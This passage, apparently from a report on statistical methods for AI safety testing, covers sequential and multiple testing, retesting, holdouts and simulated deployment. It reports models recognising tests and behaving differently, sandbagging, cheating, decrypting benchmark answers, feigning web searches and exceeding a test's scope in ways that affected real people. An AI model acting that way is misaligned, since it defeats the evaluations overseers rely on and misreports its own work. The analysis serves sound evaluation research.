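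A developer can estimate each test's power from an earlier model or from separate development data, then simulate the possible orders. Zhang and colleagues require the order to be fixed using such data before the final evaluation begins. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) goes further, searching for the graph that best serves a trial's stated goals. For an AI developer, the search would need upper limits on the alpha for severe hazards. Otherwise, it could increase the number of clearances by making the worst hazards easier to clear.

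An early failure followed by very small p-values is a sign of a poor order. In the example, the failure on evading monitoring stops the developer from clearing working exploits (p = 0.0052) and hidden instructions (p = 0.0090). The developer would have cleared the other nine hazards if evading monitoring had been tested last, and none if it had been tested first. A poor order makes hazards harder to clear but does not raise the risk of a false clearance, whereas changing the order after seeing the results does. The developer can publish the p-values of the blocked hazards and use them to plan the order for new data, but cannot count those hazards as cleared. The FDA warns that the best order is often impossible to know in advance. A developer with no strong reason to rank one hazard above another can use Holm's procedure, which does not require choosing an order in advance.

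## Repeated looks, retests and successive versions

In the example battery, the test for evading monitoring gave a p-value of 0.062, just above the 5% limit. The developer could run more trials on the same model, change the model and test it again, or leave the hazard uncleared and wait for the next version. Each option creates another chance of clearing the hazard by luck, but the corrections differ because extra trials add to data the developer has already seen, while a changed model needs its own data.

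### Looking before the test ends

Suppose a developer checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. If the test looks for a difference in either direction, as drug trials often do, the chance of a false finding is about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%. For a one-sided test, such as one meant to rule out a hazard, five looks give about 13%. Five independent tests would give 23%. Repeated looks raise the error rate less than independent tests because each look includes all the earlier data, but there is no safe number of them. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on A/B testing, notes that someone who can keep collecting data and stops at the first p-value below alpha may reject a true null hypothesis 100% of the time.

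The same thing happens with rare harms. At a threshold rate of 1 in 1,000, extending the earlier 2,995-trial test to 4,742 trials after one harmful output raises the chance of a false clearance from 5% to 7.6%.

A group sequential design allows a fixed number of looks and sets a stricter limit at each. Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should have the same limit. O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 that the limit should start very low and rise. With K equally spaced looks, their z threshold at look j is

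c × √(K/j)

where c is a constant chosen so that the overall error rate equals alpha. Both methods assume that the developer knows the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Lan and DeMets removed most of that restriction in 1983 with alpha spending. Their spending function, h(u), gives the total error probability that the developer may have used once a fraction u of the planned data is in. As *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) explains, it starts at h(0) = 0 and ends at h(1) = alpha. One common choice, for a one-sided alpha of 5%, is

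h(u) = 2 × [1 - Φ(1.96/√u)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At each look, the developer may spend the difference between h now and h at the previous look. If a look comes early or late, the developer puts the actual value of u into the function.

The table gives the largest p-value that clears a hazard at each of five equally spaced looks, for a one-sided alpha of 5%.

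| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Lan-DeMets | Alpha spent so far, Lan-DeMets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.005% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.28% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 5.0% |

Pocock's limits make it easier to clear a model early, but a model that reaches the last look needs a p-value of 0.017 or less. At 80% power, the longest possible test under Pocock is about a quarter longer than a test with a single look, while under O'Brien-Fleming it is a few per cent longer. In the example battery, the p-value for reward hacking is 0.028. If it came from the last of five looks, it would be low enough to clear the hazard under O'Brien-Fleming but not under Pocock. The p-value for critical infrastructure, 0.044, would be too high under all three methods.

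Haybittle and Peto's simpler rule uses the same very strict limit at every look before the last. With four early looks at 0.1% and a final one at 4.6%, the overall error rate is at most 5%. Since the rising limits use most of alpha at the end, *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008) finds that an elaborate Lan-DeMets boundary would improve little on this kind of rule.

These limits rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when a test expects only a few harmful outputs. A developer can instead calculate the alpha spent at each look exactly. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the developer could clear the hazard after 3,688 trials with no harmful outputs or, if there was exactly one in those trials, after 4,993 trials with no more. Each look spends 2.5%, for a total of 5%. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes this test about 92% of the time, the same as under the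 fixed plan of 4,742 trials. It passes at the first look 69% of the time, so the average length falls to about 4,090 trials.

According to *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014), the original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming tests stop early only to reject the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, they stop early only to clear it. A developer who also stops and fails the model whenever the results look bad can only lower the chance of a false clearance.

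Drug regulators and companies have been drafting common guidelines for such designs through the International Council for Harmonisation. The council endorsed a draft for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA released it in the United States that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked as not for implementation. The American Statistical Association's programme for a September 2026 workshop session, *Navigating ICH E20* (2026), still lists it as a draft.

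The draft requires companies to set their stopping rules for efficacy in advance, but does not prescribe particular statistical methods. It recommends that rules for stopping a hopeless trial be non-binding, so that continuing despite them does not raise the error rate. It also warns that early stopping exaggerates the estimated benefit, because trials tend to stop when the data are extreme. In a safety test, the corresponding mistake would be reporting too low a harm rate, so a developer who stops early should publish the stopping rule with the rate.

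Another recommendation is that only an independent committee should see interim results that compare the treatments, since people who know these results may change how they run the trial. This would be harder for AI developers to follow, because the people who run a test may work alongside those who can change the prompts, the grader or the model partway through.

### Tests that can stop at any time

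A developer may not want to plan looks at all. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes as the beginning of sequential analysis, updates the evidence after every trial. It compares two specific harm rates, here a threshold rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000. The evidence starts at 1 and changes as follows:

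- after a harmless response, multiply by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009
- after a harmful response, multiply by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1

The developer clears the hazard if the product reaches 20, which is 1/alpha for an alpha of 5%. Wald's full test also stops if the product falls to a lower limit.

A model with no harmful outputs reaches 20 after 3,327 trials, about 330 more than the fixed zero-failure test needs. Each harmful output adds about 2,560 trials. With no lower limit, a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 4,470 trials on average. The fixed test that allows four harmful outputs takes 9,151 trials and passes such a model 99.7% of the time. The saving depends on the rates and on the fixed test chosen for comparison. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% for their version when the capability is absent.

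The limit of 20 works because the product is an e-value, the measure of evidence described earlier. Each multiplier averages 1 for a model exactly at the threshold rate and less than 1 for a more dangerous model. By Ville's inequality, the product for such models has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer looks. The developer can therefore stop, continue or extend the test for any reason.

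*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses such tests to decide how wide a safety margin a robot's controller needs. In its simplest example, the null hypothesis is that at least 10% of the time, the robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Each result multiplies the evidence by 0.55 if the robot ends up closer than predicted and by 1.05 if it does not, so 62 good results in a row are enough to reach 20.

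A fixed zero-failure test would need only 29 good results. The multipliers are like bets on the next result, and those in the example are cautious. The largest bet the method allows multiplies the evidence by 1.11 after each good result and by zero after a bad one. With this bet, the evidence also reaches 20 after 29 good results, but a single bad result leaves it at zero permanently. Trakas and colleagues avoid relying on one size of bet by averaging several e-values, which gives another valid e-value.

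Wald's test has a similar weakness. If the model's true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, the test above would clear it only about half the time, however long it ran, because the bets are designed for a much safer model. Averaging over all rates below the threshold solves this.

It also gives a confidence sequence, which is a series of upper bounds, one after each trial, that all hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The developer runs the test against every threshold at once, and the bound after each trial is the lowest threshold rejected so far. After n trials with no harmful outputs, averaging evenly over the lower rates gives a bound of about 4.5/n, compared with 3/n for a fixed test. So 2,995 clean trials give a bound of 0.15% instead of 0.10%.

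The 1/alpha threshold is strict partly because it allows for unlimited looks, more than a developer with a limited budget will ever take. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, simulated a trial of one drug in ten groups of patients with different diseases, with at most 31 patients per group. Monitoring with the 1/alpha threshold used only between a third and two-fifths of the permitted error. Thresholds calculated for the trial's actual maximum length were 40–52% lower. A developer who knows the largest number of trials it can afford should do the same calculation, and use the 1/alpha threshold only when the end date is open.

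If a test can stop at any time, its trials should run in random order. If the easiest prompts come first, a model can pass before it is tested on any of the hard ones. The three-step proof for the all-pass rule still holds even if each test stops at a different time.

### Retesting after a fix

After a failed test, developers usually change the model and test it again. Suppose each change leaves one hazard exactly at its threshold rate, no other hazard is present, and every attempt uses fresh data with an alpha of 5%. The formula for independent tests then gives a 23% chance that the model passes within five attempts and a 51% chance within 14. These figures apply even if the developer sincerely tried to fix the problem each time, as long as the fixes did not work.

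Real fixes often work, and then a pass on the second attempt is good news. Suppose a fix either leaves the hazard at the threshold, where the model passes 5% of the time, or makes the model safe enough to pass 90% of the time. If half of all fixes work, about 5% of the models that pass are still dangerous, but if only one in ten works, a third are. A developer therefore needs to know how often this kind of fix has worked on this kind of hazard, which the p-value from the new test does not measure.

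The developer can keep the overall limit at 5% by dividing alpha among the attempts. With five attempts at 1% each, a zero-failure test at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 trials per attempt instead of 2,995. If the number of attempts is unknown, the developer can start at 2.5% and halve the allowance each time. As *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) points out, these allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. Each halving adds only 693 trials to the zero-failure test, so retesting this way is practical if the first test was.

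After a fix, the developer has to rerun the whole battery, not only the test that failed, because a change that reduces deception may make the model worse at resisting hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues check every slice before release for a similar reason, since an update can bring a slice that was far from its limit close to it. Keeping old passes also makes it easier to pass by luck. Suppose two hazards are at their thresholds, the fixes do nothing and the tests are independent. A developer who reruns both tests each time has a 1.2% chance of releasing the model within five attempts, compared with 5.1% for one who keeps each pass and reruns only the failures.

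### Searching among candidates

Developers can also prepare many candidate models at once, for instance by saving copies at different points in training. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with sets of up to 100 candidates, each with 2,048 trials. Every candidate was slightly too harmful to release, because its average score was 0.0205 below the existing model's and the permitted loss was 0.02. When all 100 were tested at the 5% significance level and any that passed could be released, a harmful model was released in 97.5% of runs. Testing each candidate at the 0.05% level reduced this to 3.0%.

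The high rate came from repeating the test across candidates, since 97.5% corresponds to an error rate of only about 3.6% per candidate. The simulation used independent data for each candidate, whereas neighbouring copies of a real model, tested on the same prompts, would tend to pass or fail together. A real search would therefore probably cause fewer false releases than the simulated one, though the rate could still be far above 5%.

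Zhang and colleagues tried two other remedies that kept the error rate within the target. In the first, the developer searches freely on separate development data, chooses one candidate, and tests only that one on the final data. In the second, the developer applies the fixed-sequence method to the candidates.

Both the divided alpha and the fixed order are applications of Learn-then-Test, a general method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2025 for choosing a system's settings:

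1. List the possible settings before seeing the test data.
2. For each setting, test the null hypothesis that its risk is at or above the limit.
3. Control the family-wise error rate across the settings.
4. Use any setting that passes, such as the most useful one.

Suppose, for example, that a safety filter blocks a response when its danger score exceeds a cutoff, and the developer is considering 20 cutoffs. The developer can test them all on the same prompts. If it divides an alpha of 5% equally among them, each cutoff needs 597 clean trials to rule out a harm rate of 1%. If it starts with the strictest cutoff and loosens the filter one step at a time until a test fails, each cutoff needs only 299, because every test can use the full 5%. The order is easy to choose here because a looser filter lets more through, but 20 versions of a model often have no such obvious order.

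### Reusing test items

The 23% figure is based on using fresh data for every attempt. Reusing the same prompts can make the error rate much higher, particularly if the developer trains the model on them.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 harmful requests and the model responds harmfully to 800 (8%). A test samples 100 requests and finds eight harmful responses. The developer then trains the model to refuse those eight requests, which has no effect on its other responses. The model now gives no harmful responses to the same 100 requests, and the p-value against a threshold harm rate of 5% is 0.6%. Its harm rate on the whole pool has fallen only from 8% to 7.92%. It passes every time on the old requests but would have about a 0.25% chance of passing on 100 newly sampled ones.

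Most safety training generalises better than this, but a developer who reads the failed transcripts and chooses changes that would have prevented the failures causes a weaker version of the same problem, even without training on the exact prompts. The size of the effect depends on how well the changes generalise, so no standard correction can quantify it. Zhang and colleagues treat repairing a model after a failed test as the start of a new attempt, which needs new data or a sequential design that the developer set out beforehand.

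Using new test items for each attempt is the cleanest remedy. New items can be expensive when experts have to write them, and they have to be about as hard as the old ones. A developer could write a large pool of items at the start, divide it at random and use one part for each attempt.

A locked holdout is a set of test items that the model's developers never see. It can be reused for several attempts if a separate team runs the tests and reports only whether the model passed the whole battery. Until a model passes, the developers hear only "fail", so their choice of a fifth candidate can't depend on how the first four failed on the holdout. The list of five candidates is therefore in effect fixed in advance, and testing each candidate at the 1% level keeps the chance of a false release at or below 5%, even with the same items.

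This argument fails if the team gives more detailed feedback. After a failed attempt, a report on which of ten hazards failed can take 1,023 forms, and each could lead to a different second candidate. A worst-case guarantee would have to allow for all of them. A bare "fail" protects the test but gives the developer little help in making the model safer, so it is usually better to diagnose the problem with separate development prompts and keep the holdout for the decision.

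The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, allows more detailed answers. The developer asks for an average score, and an algorithm calculates it on both the development data and the holdout. If the figures are close, the algorithm returns the development figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised limit, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts from a budget. When the budget runs out, the developer needs a new holdout.

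The method seems best suited to average scores and common failures, because the noise must be large enough to hide the effect of any one item. A test for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 may depend on whether a single item out of 3,000 produced a harmful response.

### An error allowance for a series of versions

Even if a developer tests each version only once, on fresh items, errors accumulate over the years. If 20 successive versions all have a hazard at the threshold rate, the chance of clearing at least one of them is 64%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developer set a total alpha and divide it among releases in advance.

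The table shows how many clean trials each version would need under three ways of dividing a lifetime allowance of 5%, for one hazard with a threshold rate of 1 in 1,000. The last way gives version t a share proportional to 1/t^2, and these shares also have a finite total.

| Version | Equal shares for 20 versions | Halving each time | Shares proportional to 1/t^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,989 | 3,688 | 3,492 |
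| 5 | 5,989 | 6,459 | 6,709 |
| 10 | 5,989 | 9,923 | 8,095 |
| 20 | 5,989 | 16,851 | 9,481 |

These numbers look manageable for automated tests but would be too large for trials with people. A lifetime limit also treats a developer that has released many models more strictly than a new competitor with an identical model, which is hard to defend to the developer or the public.

A yearly limit on expected false clearances avoids the ever-growing burden and still accounts for how often the developer releases. For a severe hazard with an alpha of 0.05% per release, six releases a year would produce at most 0.003 expected false clearances a year, or about one every 330 years, if the tests are sound. For a moderate hazard with an alpha of 5%, the same schedule could produce about one every three years, and the developer should decide whether that rate is acceptable before starting the schedule.

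Other methods control the false discovery rate over a sequence of tests whose length is not known in advance. In alpha investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, the tester starts with a small error allowance. A test at level a that fails to reject its null hypothesis reduces the allowance by a/(1 - a), and a rejection adds a fixed amount, such as 5 percentage points. If a tester starts with 4.75% and runs a test at 2% that does not reject, about 2.7% is left. If the next test rejects, the allowance rises to 7.7%. This controls a close relative of the false discovery rate, based on the ratio of expected wrong rejections to expected rejections.

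Later methods refine how the error allowance is divided among tests. LORD sets each test's limit according to how long ago the earlier rejections occurred. SAFFRON doesn't reduce the remaining allowance for tests with fairly small p-values, because their null hypotheses are more likely to be false.

These methods suit alarms. A team that monitors hundreds of behaviours from version to version can start from the null hypothesis of safety, and each alarm adds to the error allowance for later tests. Using the methods for clearance would repeat the padding problem described earlier, because a developer could build up its allowance by clearing easy hazards and then use it to apply a lenient test for biological weapons.

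### Drift from one version to the next

Small permitted increases in harm add up across versions even when every test gives the right answer. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 1%, and each new version is allowed to be worse than the previous one by less than 0.5 percentage points. If every version is worse by 0.4 points, each one meets the standard and will pass a large enough non-inferiority test. After ten new versions, the harm rate is 5%. No correction for multiple tests would prevent this, because none of the ten clearances is false.

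Zhang and colleagues list several ways to stop the drift, though they did not test them. A developer can compare every version with the same fixed reference. If no version may exceed the original's rate by 1 point or more, the third upgrade in this example fails, at 2.2%. The developer can also keep a running total of permitted losses and refuse more once it reaches a fixed limit, or set a target for the whole sequence.

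A fixed threshold rate, where one exists, is simpler still because it does not require keeping an old model available for comparison. When the standard is a margin above an earlier model's rate, the developer should replace that model as the reference only with a version shown to be at least as safe, not with whatever version it released last.

Evidence from an old version can count towards a new one only with an allowance for how much the risk may have changed. The certificate that Trakas and colleagues use for their robot shows that the risk was below the limit at some point in the past, so they add a buffer for how much it may have risen since. If a developer wants to claim that a new model's harm rate is below 1%, and knows that it is at most 0.3 percentage points higher than the old model's, the old model must have passed at a threshold of 0.7%. That takes 427 clean trials instead of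 the 299 needed for a 1% threshold.

Knowing the 0.3 is the difficult part. To clear a hazard by comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would need an upper bound on the difference between them, and Mythos 5.1 would need to have passed its own tests by at least that much.

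## What a joint guarantee of safety can mean

When a model passes all forty tests in a battery, each with an alpha of 5%, people may draw at least four conclusions. The table lists them, with what each one requires beyond the one above it.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Release guarantee: the procedure releases a model with a listed hazard at most 5% of the time | An all-pass rule fixed in advance, and tests whose error limits really hold |
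| Joint bounds: all forty hazard rates lie below stated bounds, with 95% confidence | A stricter error limit for each bound |
| Probable safety: this particular model probably has none of the listed hazards | The power of each test, and the probability of each hazard before testing |
| Acceptable harm: the expected harm from releasing this model is small enough | The amount of use, the harm from each failure, and what people could do without the model |

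The release guarantee comes from the three-step proof for the all-pass rule and describes what would happen if the developer used the same procedure repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues point out that it gives no probability for the particular model being tested, and that the 5% is not the share of released models that are dangerous.

Joint bounds are looser than a single bound from the same data. After 2,995 clean trials per test, each of the forty joint bounds is 0.22%, compared with 0.10% for a single bound.

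### From an error limit to a probability

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that one particular hazard is present, and that its presence would not affect the other tests. If the hazard is present at the threshold rate, the model passes the test for it 5% of the time. If the hazard is absent, the model passes with a probability equal to the test's power. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hazard is present after a pass is

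prior × alpha / [prior × alpha + (1 - prior) × power]

With a power of 90%, this comes to 0.015/(0.015 + 0.63), or 2.3%. With a power of 10%, it is 0.015/(0.015 + 0.07), or 17.6%.

Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have the hazard, and about 15 of those would pass whichever test was used. The stronger test would also pass 630 of the 700 safe models, but the weaker one would pass only 70, so dangerous models would make up about 2% of releases under the stronger test and 18% under the weaker one. Both tests provide the same release guarantee. If a developer publishes alpha without power, readers therefore can't work out how reassuring a pass is.

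Readers who disagree about the prior probability of danger can calculate their own posterior from alpha and power. With an alpha of 5% and a power of 90%, a pass divides the odds of danger by 18. A reader who started with a 10% probability of danger would end at 0.6%, and one who started at 50% would end at 5.3%.

The all-pass rule needs no division of alpha, but the chance that a model which passes every test still has at least one hazard grows with the number of hazards. If each of forty hazards independently had a 30% chance of being present, a model that passed all forty tests at 90% power would still have a 61% chance of having at least one. The release guarantee would hold because only about one model in 40 million would pass, but most of the models released would be hazardous. If each hazard instead had a 1% chance of being present, the chance of at least one would fall from 33% before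 testing to 2.2% after the model passed all forty tests.

Outside evaluators often express this kind of conclusion in words. METR judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. Readers cannot work out a prior or a test's statistical power from such a verdict, but it is about the specific model being evaluated.

### Adding up the harm

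A model can be below the threshold for every hazard and still do a lot of harm in total. If each of forty hazards occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, their combined rate could still be almost 4%, or nearly 40,000 harmful outputs in a million uses.

The true total could be much lower. Finding no failures in 2,995 ordinary uses, each checked for all forty hazards, would put the combined rate below 0.1%, if the sample resembles real use and the checks miss nothing. Such a sample would contain few serious attacks, so it could not replace the separate tests for severe hazards.

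The number of harmful outputs is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose one of the forty hazards does $1 million of damage each time it occurs and the other 39 do $10. If every hazard occurred as often as its bound allows, a million uses would cause about $1 billion of damage from the one hazard and $390,000 from all the others.

The damage also depends on what people could have done without the model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people with only ordinary tools. Their design also tests the model alone, to separate collaboration from cases where a person just passes on the model's answer. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

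Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would matter, and give a fivefold increase as an example. With that threshold, the biology trial described earlier would rule out the effect of concern, because the upper end of its interval for the ratio was 2.62. But a fivefold increase seems a lenient limit for biological weapons.

### Hazards that nobody listed

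The calculations so far cover only the hazards on the developer's list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a different kind of behaviour that came to light in a test of hacking skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test's scores alone would not have shown this.

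A developer cannot set a threshold rate for a behaviour nobody has thought of. But it can search a large sample of responses for anything unusual, and calculate how common a new behaviour would have to be for the search to almost certainly find it.

### OpenAI's simulated deployment

OpenAI has tried this with real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The method has five steps:

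1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use AI graders to measure how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

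The team tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out business accounts, coding agents, use of OpenAI's developer interface and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where they could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before, the forecasts were right in 12 and the usual tests in seven. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

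For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, though it revised them after the model's release. The forecasts beat a naive guess of no change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories, and were no better on average. Among the 11 categories that changed most, they beat that guess in eight. They also beat estimates from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, but the team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes and does not treat the result as confirmed.

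The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The naive guess of 11.0 was much closer. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

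For a release decision, the direction of forecast errors matters as much as their size. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 12 categories and too high in seven. If OpenAI had set a limit of ten cases per 100,000 for calculator hacking, the forecast would have easily met it, and a larger sample would have made the forecast more precise without correcting the error.

The team also made a formal claim about unlisted hazards. It predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and tested this on about 700,000 conversations from the weeks after release. The claim rests on two assumptions:

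- there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour
- the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample

The team divided an error allowance of 5% equally among the ten possible kinds, as in a Bonferroni correction, so each kind received 0.5%. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The audit found no new kind, so the prediction held.

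The cap of ten matters little, because raising it to 100 would raise the threshold only to 0.0034%. Perfect detection matters far more. If the audit overlooked one in five of the behaviours that appeared often enough, the chance of missing any given behaviour would be at least 20%, however large the sample. If it recognised only a tenth of individual examples and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would be ten times as high.

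There is little evidence that detection is perfect. In a retrospective check, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. Williams and colleagues describe this as limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour. To detect deception, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions, and future models' reasoning may reveal them less reliably.

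The 0.003% claim also could not inform the release, because it used conversations that took place afterwards. A developer could audit 700,000 simulated replies beforehand, but a behaviour might be rarer in simulation than in real use. If it could be 21 times rarer, as calculator hacking was, the audit would rule out only real rates above 0.06%. Either audit would probably miss very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

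Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Agents that run commands and edit files are harder to simulate, because the results depend on the state of outside systems. In a test on OpenAI's internal coding work, another model imitated those systems, with access to the original conversation, the code and records of past commands. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

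### When one cause defeats every test

The release guarantee depends on each test's error limit, and some problems can break all of these limits at once. The model may recognise tests and behave better in them, or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills. Testers may get less out of the model than later users do, because they give it weaker tools or less computing time. After release, people may use the model in ways that none of the tests covered.

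The hazard in the earlier example had a 30% prior probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the hazard hides it in every test. A model that hides the hazard passes as often as a safe one. The table shows the probability that a model has the hazard given that it passed, with the power held at 90%.

| Alpha | No shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
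| 1% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.125% (5% divided by 40) | 0.06% | 4.2% |
| Close to zero | Close to zero | 4.1% |

Corrections and extra trials reduce the risk of an unlucky sample but not the risk of a shared cause, so the last column never falls below 4.1%. The shared cause has a larger effect for a model with all forty hazards. Its chance of passing all forty tests was about 10^-52 in the earlier calculation, which assumed the tests were independent. With a 10% chance of a shared cause and a joint power of 80%, that chance is about 8%.

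Kaur makes a related point about combining different kinds of evidence. If a model adopts a single way of behaving whenever it classifies its situation as a test, all the test results reflect its safety only through that choice. Together, the results cannot provide more information about the model's safety than the choice does, so the limits on how much each kind of evidence can show can no longer be added together.

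Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble ordinary use. They prove that an average score over both settings cannot reveal this gap. For example, one model might refuse every harmful request in test-like settings and none in ordinary ones, while another refuses half in both. If the settings are mixed equally, both models score 50%, however many runs the developer averages. The developer can tell the models apart only by measuring each setting separately.

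In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%, so it appears to pass. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the real rate is 25%. A developer who knew the largest possible gap between the test rate and the real rate could subtract it from the limit, as with drift between versions. A gap of 3 points would lower the limit for tests to 7%, but with a gap of 20 points, even a model that never schemed in tests could not be shown to meet the 10% limit in real use.

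Some conclusions hold despite such a gap. A model that has done something dangerous in a test can do it, at least under those conditions. An upper limit on a behaviour also holds if the test made that behaviour more likely than ordinary use would. Claims that deception or concealed ability stays below a threshold are the least reliable, because a model that recognised the test would be most likely to suppress those behaviours.

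Changes in use are a separate problem and can be large even when the model stays the same. In the OpenAI data, the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude later changes in use from their guarantee.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

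Models now commonly recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge whether transcripts come from tests or real use, four open-source models scored 0.78 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The leading closed models also did well above chance. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 the same question, and the model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions explained much of this.

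Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of coding-benchmark problems and under 1% of real conversations.

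AI models are recognizing safety tests more often. Mythos 5.2 seemed to act on a belief that it was in a test in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models, according to cheema. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

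It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model took more covert actions when its reasoning about being in a test was suppressed, and fewer when such reasoning was added. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites work on open-weight models in which similar changes had little or no effect.

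In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the results hold more widely, a low cheating rate in a test that the model can recognise would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

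cheema's complaint is that Anthropic measures how often recognition occurs but gives little idea of how much it changes behaviour. The size of that change is what a developer would need in order to adjust a threshold. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

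Simulated deployment helps because its prompts come from real conversations. On three measures of test recognition, OpenAI's simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, while conventional alignment tests often scored hundreds of times higher. The method is therefore a useful check on the other tests in a battery, at least for behaviours common enough to appear in ordinary conversations.

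### How safety cases combine the evidence

A battery of tests cannot show that its own assumptions hold, so a developer has to argue for them separately. The developer can do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system.

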